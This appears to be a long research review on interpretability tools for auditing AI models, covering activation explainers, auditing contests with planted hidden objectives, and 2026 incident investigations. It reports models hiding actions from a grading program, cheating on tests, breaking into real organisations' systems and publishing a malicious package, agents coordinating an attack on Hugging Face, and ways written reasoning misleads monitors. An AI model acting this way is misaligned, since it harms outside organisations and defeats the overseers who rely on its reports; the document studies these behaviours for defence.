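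More training does not solve these problems. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that explanations predicted a model's behaviour better as training went on, but also contained more unsupported details. In the Claude NLAs, the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training. Bazzani and Mossing found that some useful content, such as the method a model used to solve a mathematics problem, faded after the first 100 of 500 training steps, while the reconstruction score kept rising.

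Rewarding verifiably true claims in a short final phase of training made the explanations more accurate. When Bazzani and Mossing applied the reward throughout training, the explanations became vague, presumably because vague statements are rarely false. Dingeto instead trains the model under study so that a simple probe can read chosen facts from its activations. Researchers can then use the probe to check the verbaliser, but only on facts chosen in advance. The largest model in these experiments had 160 million parameters.

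### Editing the explanation

One check is to change what the decoder found and see whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. With an NLA, the investigator edits the explanation z into z′, passes both through the reconstructor R, and steers with the difference:

Δ = R(z′) − R(z)

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the explanations did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation at a single token and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers much more often. A random vector had less effect.

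This is good evidence that the reconstructor has learned how the model represents reward and punishment. It is weaker evidence that the original explanation was right, because a vector that means "even numbers are penalised" might have the same effect wherever it is added. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

Removing the decoded content does not require a reconstructor. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for recognising a test, the model sometimes showed malicious tendencies it had not shown before. This is more useful to an auditor than the words alone because it shows what the model might do if it did not recognise the test.

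### Secrets the text does not contain

A decoder can also succeed by text inversion, which means recovering the prompt from the activations and answering from that text alone. Planted secrets help rule this out. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), three copies of one model, each trained to hide a different word, processed identical text. The verbaliser named a different word for each copy, so it must have used something other than the text.

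Planted secrets are a limited test because researchers choose ones that they can put into words and score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to put the trigger of its own backdoor into words, even when other methods can detect it. An NLA might then miss the trigger even if it does well on secret words.

### Comparing with a reader that sees only the text

For an ordinary transcript, the natural control is a model that gets the same question and the text but no activations. Bauer and colleagues ran this control on cases in which Qwen3 8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The original oracle's explanations scored 1.26 out of 5 when it had only the last activation and 2.10 when it had the last 50. The latter score was better than that of Qwen's own explanations from the full text. Bauer and colleagues note that in many other settings an investigator can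 learn as much by reading the written reasoning.

The result of such a comparison depends on which model reads the text. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3 8B to judge an author's age group or native language, or the period in which a book was written. For almost all of the 32 wordings of the question, Qwen was more accurate when given an NLA's descriptions of its activations than when given the text itself. The activations therefore held information that Qwen could not report when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate than Qwen from the text alone. An auditor who can use a stronger model than the one under study should compare the decoder with that model. This is not possible when the model under study is the most capable one available.

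Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether NLAs can reveal when a cue caused an answer, which was the question behind the hint experiments. They showed Qwen 30 questions with a mark beside the right option, then one with the mark beside a wrong option. When Qwen got the last question wrong, a judge had to tell from the NLA's explanation whether the mark was responsible. The judge's accuracy stopped improving early in NLA training, and none of the changes to the method clearly helped. One possible reason is that activations contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 study in which several decoding methods, including NLAs, predicted the effect of editing a prompt no better than a reader with only the transcript. A defender who can rerun the model can instead remove the suspected cue and see whether the answer changes.

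## Auditing contests: do explanations find what testing misses? (from 2025)

Most tests of explanations involve something researchers already know to ask about, such as a secret word or a cue in the prompt. Defenders usually don't know what is wrong with a model, or whether anything is. An auditing game recreates this problem by having one group plant a flaw in a model and investigators try to find it without knowing what it is. The first group can check the investigators' answers and measure how much a tool helps by comparing investigators with and without it. This is a fairer test of usefulness than asking whether an explanation looks convincing.

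### A hidden objective

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which four teams of researchers investigated a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had deliberately given a flaw. The flaw concerned reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training. Anthropic invented 52 faults that reward models might have, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. It taught Claude that reward models really have these faults, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. Claude also exploited the other five without being trained to. Nothing connects the 52 behaviours except the belief that reward models favour them, so Anthropic concluded that Claude had learned a general objective of pleasing reward models. Claude admitted this objective at first, so Anthropic also trained it to hide the objective.

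After an open-ended investigation, each team received one of the odd behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. The teams had different levels of access to the model and its training data. Three teams found the right answer through the small part of the training data that described the faults. They could then read the full list or ask the model for it. The fourth team had no access to the training data and failed.

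The fastest team examined the model's internals. One researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with worrying behaviours and looked through the SAE features it activated, which led to the documents about reward models within 90 minutes. Anthropic's researchers later found the documents equally well by using the same sentence in a semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query. The sentence and the documents were both about AI systems misbehaving, so finding them did not require access to the model or extracting knowledge it was hiding, as the SAE had first seemed to do.

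The two methods did differ on a less obvious query. If an auditor wants to know why a model put chocolate in an omelette recipe, searching the training data for the recipe finds only more recipes. But some of the SAE features that were active while the model wrote the recipe were about faults in reward models, and turning these on and off showed that they caused the model to add chocolate.

The omelette example is better evidence for SAEs than the contest itself. Anthropic did not vary access to the model's internals and access to its training data separately, so the results cannot show which of them the winners needed. With only four teams, skill or luck could also explain the differences. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the ranking, and notes that real flaws may not be traceable to a small set of documents.

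### Fifty-six models to audit

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used a language model as the investigator and built 56 models for it to audit. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that plays a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others depend on context. Some of the models give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, for example, and others subtly favour Russia's interests in discussions of policy.

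The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents about tests that had found the behaviour in this assistant. Before any further training, the models trained on documents confessed to the behaviour on about 51% of test prompts, compared with about 9% for the models trained on conversations.

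Two methods were used to suppress confessions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained a model to imitate conversations from which another model had removed the confessions. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) also used the original confessions as examples of what not to write, and reduced both rates to 2% or less. Combining the two planting methods and two suppression methods for each of the 14 behaviours gives 56 models.

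The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had an extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. The investigator audited each target 16 times in each configuration, for a total of 11,648 audits.

Five of the tools used the target's internals: an SAE, the logit lens, an activation oracle and two kinds of steering. The others were black-box. Prefilling forces a reply to begin with words the investigator chooses. User sampling makes the target write the user's next message, and text completion makes it continue raw text without the chat format. Petri is an automated auditor that holds test conversations with the target and summarises the most worrying ones. The scaffolded version of a black-box tool uses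 another model to write 20 or 100 varied inputs, runs them all and returns the results.

| Tool added to chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without scaffolding | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

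These figures come from a revised version of the paper. In their March 2026 announcement, Sheshadri and colleagues reported about 37% for chat alone and more than 50% for the best scaffolded tools.

The best result depends heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in more than 80% of audits of models trained on documents. These models make up half of the collection, so the method's overall success rate of 58.0% implies only about 31% for models trained on conversations, which is lower than the overall rate for chat alone. Continuing raw text probably leads a model to reproduce documents like those in its training data. Microsoft's backdoor scanner also uses this tendency.

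The results for the internal tools were mixed. The next table gives their average success rate relative to chat alone, in percentage points.

| Planted with | Confessions suppressed with SFT | Confessions suppressed with KTO |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | +6.7 | −3.5 |
| Conversations | Less than 1 either way | −3.8 |

Each baseline is based on 224 audits, so chance could easily explain the losses of three or four points. But the table shows no sign that the tools help on the harder models. On models trained with conversations and KTO, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

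Averages can hide cases where one tool helps a lot. Some of the models express scepticism towards AI regulation, but only when a conversation turns to specific laws. According to the announcement, on models trained with documents and SFT, the investigator found this behaviour in 88% of audits with an activation oracle and 0% with chat alone. In the revised paper, the figures are 14 of 16 audits with the oracle and 1 of 16 with chat alone. With SAE features, the investigator succeeded in 8 of 16, because features about AI governance led it to ask about AI policy. Scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion, which do not use the model's internals, each succeeded in 15 of 16 audits.

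None of the internal tools helped with the models that favour Anthropic's researchers. User sampling helped because a target trained on conversations with such users also wrote messages from people who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the target treated users from different companies. With the scaffolded version of user sampling, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of the SFT model trained on documents and 14 of 16 audits of the SFT model trained on conversations.

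All these success rates use a lenient standard. An audit counted as a success if one of ten guesses was right, so in practice a defender would still have to rule out the other nine. Every target also had a planted behaviour, so the rates do not measure how often an investigator would report a flaw in a sound model.

### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool's output without the investigator. In one test, they gave the output to Claude Haiku 4.5 in a single prompt and asked for ten guesses. In another, a larger model that had been told the planted behaviour judged whether the output contained strong evidence of it. Some tools did well in these tests but did not help the investigator. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap. The test with the larger model probably makes the gap look bigger than it is, because evidence is easier to recognise when the answer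 is already known.

One of three suggested causes is that the investigator uses good tools too little. It never used plain text completion in two thirds of the audits where that tool was available. When prefilling the target's responses, it often chose opening words that the target would probably have written anyway. Scaffolding helps because it generates many varied inputs without relying on the investigator to think of them.

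Another cause is that noisy output distracts the investigator from better ideas. After reading Petri's summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often as it did with chat alone. In half of the audits where it read them, it used those questions to check suspicions that came from the summaries, such as a drive for self-preservation. The summaries helped it detect models that agree with mistaken users, which it found in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 for chat alone. But it found models with a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, compared with 60 for chat alone. Steering towards honesty did more harm, because it made targets confess to faults they did not have.

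Activation oracles' vague or invented answers can distract an investigator in the same way. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* also reports such answers.

The third cause is that relevant evidence doesn't always lead the investigator to the right hypothesis. Some targets cheat on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returns the expected answers to the tests. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, which are closely related to this behaviour, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Black-box evidence can fail in the same way. Petri's summaries described one target becoming more enthusiastic during a conversation, but the investigator mistook this for flattery.

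### Behaviours that nobody planted

Success on planted flaws may not carry over to flaws that arise in ordinary training. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested internal tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. Their program, CHIVE, takes prompts, mostly from real conversations, and samples 30 replies to each. A language model picks out unexpected behaviour and looks for its cause by editing the prompt and sampling again. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies, apparently because the function's parameters were named "max" and "min". When the program renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

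The researchers then showed Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked for the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. They counted an edit as effective if it changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if by at most 15. In some conditions, Opus could also call an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times. None of these tools improved its predictions over those it made from the conversation alone. The result was the same for a second target model, and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. It also held after Claude Fable 5 spent a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool.

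Opus judged explanations that another model had already proposed, so this experiment was not an auditing game. But it suggests why the same tools can succeed in auditing games. Narrow training on a planted flaw often leaves a concept active that appears nowhere in the prompt, such as a secret word, and an investigator can notice that it is out of place. The cause of an ordinary error is usually in the prompt, where anyone can read it, but the investigator needs to know which part caused the error. The tools rarely show this, and the NLA's output explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

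Karvonen and colleagues treat the result as a warning, not as proof that the tools are useless. Most of the behaviours were simple, and anyone could find their causes by rerunning the model. But developers tend to use these tools when no such check is available, for example to ask whether a model believed it was hiding something. The researchers recommend treating causal claims from these tools as suggestive until an intervention confirms them.

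### Searching for patterns of failure from outside

Behavioural search can also find patterns in unplanted errors. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) developed *ProbeLLM*, a program that needs only a model's answers. It starts with questions from existing benchmarks and grows a tree of new ones. Some steps look for subjects that it has not covered, while others make small changes to a question to see whether the same error recurs. To decide which question u's follow-up v to expand next, the program computes

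score(v) = E(v)/N(v) + β √(ln N(u) / N(v))

where N(v) is the number of new questions it has already derived from v and E(v) is the number of those that the model got wrong. The first term favours questions that have led to many errors, and the second favours those that the program has hardly explored. Suppose N(u) = 100 and β = 0.5. A follow-up with 30 errors in 60 tries scores 0.64, while one with 2 errors in 5 tries scores 0.88, so the program expands the less explored one.

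To find the patterns, the program groups failures by the question and the kind of mistake. It shows a language model typical failures from each group, failures at the group's edge, and similar questions that the target answered correctly. Comparing these helps the language model describe where the weakness stops.

Across five benchmarks, the 12 target models answered 31% to 90% of the generated questions wrongly. For Llama 3.1 8B, the program found 19 groups of failures, compared with four among the model's errors on the existing benchmarks. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it found 11, compared with two. A test cost less than $0.10 on average. But in the five models for which Huang and colleagues report this figure, 32% to 51% of the failures did not fit any group.

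The resulting descriptions show what kinds of input lead to errors but not the mechanism behind them, as with the patterns that Tong and colleagues found in CLIP. *ProbeLLM* also works only on questions whose answers a program can check. A search for jailbreaks or hidden loyalties would need a judge that can recognise the bad behaviour, and AuditBench's investigators often failed to recognise it.

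### Is behavioural search the better buy?

Auditors have strong reasons to spend their budget on behavioural search. Scaffolded black-box tools did best in AuditBench, including in the case that looked most favourable to an activation oracle. They also work on closed commercial models and don't need a dictionary or decoder trained for each new model. Their evidence is easier to check, because a prompt that makes a model misbehave demonstrates the flaw, whereas an auditor who finds a suspicious feature still needs such a prompt or an intervention to demonstrate it.

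Internal tools might still be worth using if they pointed to causes that nobody would otherwise think of. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which an NLA had pointed to the cause of a strange behaviour. In every case, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

The opposing view is that these contests favour behavioural search. Sheshadri and colleagues checked that every planted behaviour appeared readily in suitable conversations, so a large and varied set of prompts had a good chance of producing it. The flaws that worry defenders most may almost never appear in a test. A backdoor appears only when its trigger is present, and in the audit gap that Jiang and colleagues demonstrated, a model can pass static tests yet comply when someone perturbs its activations. In an earlier auditing game that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, black-box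 access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

The tools in AuditBench were also unequal. The scaffolded black-box tools accepted hints from the investigator and generated new prompts each time. The SAE, the logit lens and the activation oracle took no instructions and always returned readings from the same 50 general prompts. A small model limited to these fixed readings is a poor substitute for the winning researcher in Anthropic's game, who could choose a prompt and search through the features.

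An investigator who reads only a tool's written answers can miss a useful signal. On a test for flattery, an activation oracle's yes-or-no answers were right 50% of the time, no better than chance, because it tended to answer "no" to everything. When Bauer and colleagues instead compared the scores of the "yes" and "no" tokens, the oracle had an AUROC of 83%.

But planted flaws can favour internal tools too. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small models three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that the models showed each habit about equally often. They then tried to detect the habits with activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. Success still varied widely with the training method.

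In one method, the researchers added the habit to the data for a normal stage of training instead of teaching it separately afterwards. This is closer to how a real flaw might arise, and it often made the habit harder to read from the activations. When they copied the habit into a new model by training that model on the first one's replies, detection became much harder still. The internal tools may therefore work less well on real flaws than on planted ones.

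The existing evidence favours starting with behavioural search to find flaws that appear in response to plausible prompts. There is much less evidence about flaws that almost never appear, because the contests contained few of them.

### An experiment that could separate the two views

Such an experiment would vary how rarely a flaw appears while keeping the flaw itself the same. If a fraction q of prompts produce the behaviour, a search that tries n prompts at random misses it with probability

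(1 − q)ⁿ

One call to a scaffolded tool in AuditBench runs up to 100 prompts. If each random prompt has a 1% chance of revealing the behaviour, a full call misses it 37% of the time. If the chance is 0.01%, ten full calls miss it about 90% of the time. A clever investigator will do better than random prompts, but the calculation shows roughly how rare flaws must be to test the method's limits.

At each level of rarity, investigators would have behavioural tools, internal tools, both or neither, with the same amount of computing power. The internal tools would need scaffolding as good as that of the behavioural tools, including a model that chooses prompts for them and summarises their output. Behavioural search should keep its lead as the flaw becomes rarer if it is more effective for the same computing power, but that lead should shrink and eventually reverse if the contests have been unfair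 to internal tools. Both kinds of tools might also fail, which would mean that neither can find the flaws that matter most.

The experiment would also need both strong and weak investigators, since behavioural tools may have done better partly because Claude Haiku struggled to use the others. Some investigators should unknowingly receive internal readings from a different model. If they do as well as those with genuine readings, the readings are not helping. Some targets should have no planted flaw, to measure false alarms. The planted flaws should come from ordinary training stages as well as from narrow training afterwards, because Szablewski and colleagues' results suggest that this choice alone could change which tools succeed. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their models and investigator, so other researchers could build on these.

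## Investigating real failures of frontier models (from 2025)

When a flaw arises by accident in ordinary training, investigators have no known correct explanation to check their findings against. Since 2025, developers have used tools that examine a model's internals to investigate such flaws in their most capable models, both before release and after a model has done damage.

### Internal evidence in system cards

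When Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it found that the model was much better than earlier models at recognising tests. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* (2026) explains that this made it hard to tell whether the model behaved well in general or only when it seemed to be under observation.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded by steering the model against recognising tests. If the model behaves worse once it no longer recognises a test, its original score was too favourable. Anthropic concluded that the model's test recognition was not malicious, but even a harmless tendency to behave better in tests makes the scores a poorer guide to ordinary use. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a statement by Google DeepMind researchers who study model internals, uses the Anthropic team's work as its motivating example.

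In 2026, tools that examine a model's activations revealed misconduct by Claude Mythos Preview that the model had left out of its written reasoning. The tools were sparse autoencoders and a verbaliser that describes activations in words, according to Failure-First, a third-party analysis of the system card. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) reports that features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active while the model broke rules. In one training episode, the activations indicated that the model was working out how to hide its actions from the program grading it, but the model didn't mention this in its scratchpad.

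Despite these findings, Anthropic's risk report called Mythos Preview apparently its best-aligned released model, while warning that it sometimes took concerning actions to get around obstacles. Nearly all the severe incidents came from earlier internal versions. A critic quoted in thezvi's *Claude Mythos* objected that Anthropic could claim only that the model had achieved record scores on the company's own alignment tests, because a more capable model is also better at predicting what an examiner wants to see. Evidence from the model's internals can partly address this objection, but only for concepts that the tools can detect.

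### Break-ins during security tests

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found three such incidents among 141,006 test runs, and later found a fourth. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a secret piece of text. The prompt said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

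Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models often wrote in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation. It made a similar argument in a letter to Congress that it later walked back, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). By 31 August it blamed security failures and two faults in the models, which ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* (2026) quotes as "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The UK government's AI Security Institute also reported a separate incident that a misconfiguration could not explain. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) says that testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and that it then took unauthorised actions.

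In September, Anthropic published a full assessment of the July incidents and admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. In the worst incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

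### Did the model treat the target as real?

Investigators first tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that the systems were real. They showed separate copies of the model each result its tools had returned during the incident, without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of these results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated the results as real for only 1% of its actions. It treated them as part of a simulation for 72% and did not address the question for 27%. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the copies had to answer a question that the original model could ignore. But the original model usually did address the question, and wrongly treated the results as simulated.

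The investigators also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after deciding to upload the package, the model acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. This fell to about 15% some 180 actions later, and to close to zero when the model published the package.

The answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. When told that its answer was a private note, the model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers, compared with 13% otherwise. When it admitted some risk, the investigators asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission in 56% of these cases and stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. These answers cannot all have been accurate reports of what the model believed, but the contradictions don't show which were inaccurate.

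### What in the context drove the attack

To find what caused an action, Anthropic edited the transcript at a point shortly before the action, restarted the model from there and recorded whether it still took the action. This resampling tests causes in much the same way as changing activations, except that the investigator changes the text.

When Mythos 5 was about to commit to the upload, adding signs of a real network raised the share of replies saying the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The model still acted outside its test environment in about 45% of runs. Telling the model explicitly that the host was live on the public internet stopped the planned upload, but in 22% of runs the model then looked for a simulated way to do it.

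The model's own recent activity also affected its behavior. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, 55% with one turn in between, and 40% with three. Anthropic calls this the "momentum effect". If it is general, a limit stated once at the start of a long session will offer little protection, and an operator would do better to repeat it just before risky steps.

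The other two incidents that Anthropic studied in depth had different causes.

| Model | How its reasoning described the target | Edit with a large effect | Edit with a smaller effect or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Part of a simulation | Explicit statement that the host was live | Signs of a real network |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | Notice forbidding access: contact with the site fell from 69% to 23% | Record showing an established business: 67% |
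| Internal research model | Part of a replica of the internet | Reasoning that began by calling the target real: the model stopped in 100% of runs | Reasoning with a neutral opening: it stopped in 14% |

Opus 4.7 already described the company as real, so training models to recognise real networks would not have stopped it. It needed to check whether it had permission.

The internal research model stopped on its own in the original run, after it recognised a company's name. But when investigators replayed ten actions from that point, it stopped in only 5.5% of runs. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each further ten actions, it would have had about a 68% chance of stopping within 200. If its decisions depended on one another, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is more likely.

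### What the activations added

Anthropic applied two tools to Mythos 5's activations. One of them, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that precedes a given word in a large body of text. In sentences that called the environment simulated, readings for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" were elevated at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control, although the text itself contained no hedging.

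A natural language autoencoder (NLA) gave a similar hint. The model explicitly called the environment simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of these (19%) the NLA indicated that it was real. In one case, the model wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, while the NLA described a real one. The model may have had doubts that it didn't state, but "real" might also mean only that the page looked genuine. The 19% is hard to interpret without the same measurement from a network that really was simulated.

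The NLA also described some of the model's answers to investigators as rationalisation. This description was stable in 103 of the 2,430 answers (4%) in which Mythos 5 said its actions were harmless. Anthropic points out that a phrase such as "building a justification for continuing" may only summarise what the model was writing.

The internal research model provided a better comparison. Investigators asked whether it would continue if it knew that its target was real. In 210 of 300 answers, it said no but continued, and 10 of these answers had a stable rationalisation signal. Anthropic found no such signal in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. However, the model said no and did not continue in only 15 of the 300 answers. Even if the signal were as common in these answers as in the 210 (about 5%), a sample of 15 would contain none almost half the time, so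 the comparison is weak unless it included many answers to other questions.

Anthropic calls the internal evidence only weakly suggestive and inconclusive on its own. It trusts the written reasoning and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have more experience with them. Its change of verdict therefore rests mainly on experiments with text. Anthropic's researchers disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief, and the assessment does not settle whether Mythos 5 knew its targets were real.

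The written reasoning can also mislead a defender. Anthropic replayed the incident to a monitoring program, which flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it could not read the model's reasoning. When it could, it flagged about 1%, because it too accepted the claim that everything was simulated.

### Looking for a cause in training

Anthropic found no single cause for the biased reasoning, but a likely contributor was the lack of certain training tasks. These tasks are deliberately impossible, and the model earns reward only by accepting this. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 with them and one without, and released the one without because employees found it more usable. It later took a copy of the model from midway through training and continued training it with a wider range of these tasks. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where higher is worse, this copy averaged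 about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now calls removing the tasks a mistake.

The company also built simulated versions of the incident to see which models would repeat it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs, always after stating that the environment was fake. They were right, so these results may be a poor guide to how the models would act on a real network.

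### The attack on Hugging Face

Anthropic had searched its records because OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* (Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, 2026) reports that the breach involved three models and took only hours. Hugging Face used an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai for its forensic analysis because it could not rely on an American one.

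OpenAI's inquiry concluded on 20 July that the company's own agents had probably carried out the attack. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates advanced models, then studied how and why they did it. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main aim was to learn how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

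METR's evidence therefore consists of what the agents did and wrote. This is strong evidence of coordination, because agents that work together through messages have to write down much of their plan. METR's conclusion about motive is less certain, since Anthropic had to revise its first account after relying on what a model wrote.

Anthropic recreated the attack and tested a possible cause in training. None of its eight production models attacked a simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had trained in environments that encourage cheating did so in 38% of runs. This supports the idea that rewarding cheating can lead to such attacks, but it does not show that OpenAI's models were trained this way.

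### A change of priorities

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its focus. The team had mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now concentrates on detecting misconduct that models do not put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Much of this work should be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months, though the team also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

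One reason Lindsey gives is that written reasoning is becoming harder to monitor. Another is that more incidents need a public explanation. He argues that investigating them often depends on what a model was "thinking" or which parts of the context drove its decisions, and that these are natural questions for research on internals. The Mythos 5 case supports him only in part. Editing the transcripts showed which parts of the context drove the model's decisions, but the activations did not settle what it was thinking. Monitoring may be the stronger reason, because a monitor that reads activations does not have to rely on the model's written justifications.

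Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues described it as a turn from ambitious reverse engineering to problems on which they could measure progress. The change reflects a judgement about what will help soon, and some researchers still expect more from ambitious reverse engineering. Only two months before Lindsey's announcement, Cammarata had argued that most neurons are already readable.

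### Who gets to look inside

Almost all the internal evidence about these models comes from the companies that built them. Anthropic published the full Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can challenge the company's reading of it, but they cannot repeat the NLA analysis without the model's activations. Anthropic also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. In describing METR's access, Anthropic mentions transcripts and conversations with employees, but not weights or activations.

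In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that auditors should have wider access to models, because white-box access lets them search for attacks more effectively and check a developer's explanation independently. They proposed technical, physical and legal safeguards to keep the models from leaking.

The security objection is that each person with access to a model's weights is another way someone might steal them. After the incidents, Anthropic began reducing the number of accounts with such access, ITPro reports. It has also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (2026). In the same period, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for laws giving outside evaluators access like an employee's. The two policies are compatible if evaluators work inside the company's secure systems and cannot copy the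 weights.

OpenAI began a limited version of this arrangement in November 2026 with METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) sets out the terms. Depending on the assessment, the evaluators can use model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Goodfire's researchers will analyse the models' internals to monitor and debug training. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. Among other things, it will test the claim that reasoning behind any attempt to subvert safeguards would be detectable.

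Confidentiality limits what the public will learn from this work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

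Evaluators also need freedom to choose their methods. If they can only read the output of a developer's own decoder, they inherit its errors. With access to activations and enough computing power, they could train a second decoder, or run the first decoder on a network known to be simulated and count how often its output describes the network as real.

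## Why an explanation cannot show that a model has no weaknesses

Suppose outside evaluators get the weights, the activations and all the computing power they ask for. If they find a weakness, they can prove it with one example, such as a prompt that makes the model reveal a password. Anyone can rerun the prompt, and it works even if the explanation that led to it was wrong. To show that no weakness remains, the evaluators would have to rule out every input and every mechanism. An error in their explanation could go unnoticed, because there would be no failing prompt for others to check.

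Barez and colleagues describe four classes of risk in relying on research into model internals. Epistemic risk is false confidence from an incomplete or mistaken analysis, and they suggest it may be the most insidious of the four. Operational risk is the chance that a tool stops working in deployment without anyone noticing. Adversarial risk is the dual-use problem that steering research raised. Opportunity cost is the protection lost when work on internals delays simpler safeguards.

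### The part nobody examined

Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computation and reports that it found no circuit for deception. The circuit could be in the other 70%. Suppose the team had started with a 10% suspicion that such a circuit existed, thought it equally likely to be anywhere, and used a method that never misses a circuit in the part it covers. Finding nothing would lower the suspicion only to 7.2%:

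0.1 × 0.7 / (1 − 0.1 × 0.3) = 0.072

To lower it to 1%, the team would have to examine about 91% of the computation. Even this assumes the location is random, but an attacker would choose a place that auditors tend to skip.

Checking the 1,000 features that seem most relevant to malice cannot show that a model is safe, even if none of them causes deception. In a dictionary of 30 million features, like the one Anthropic used for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 1,000 features are about 0.003% of the total. Features with harmless labels can also contribute to deception, so choosing features by label could miss the ones that matter.

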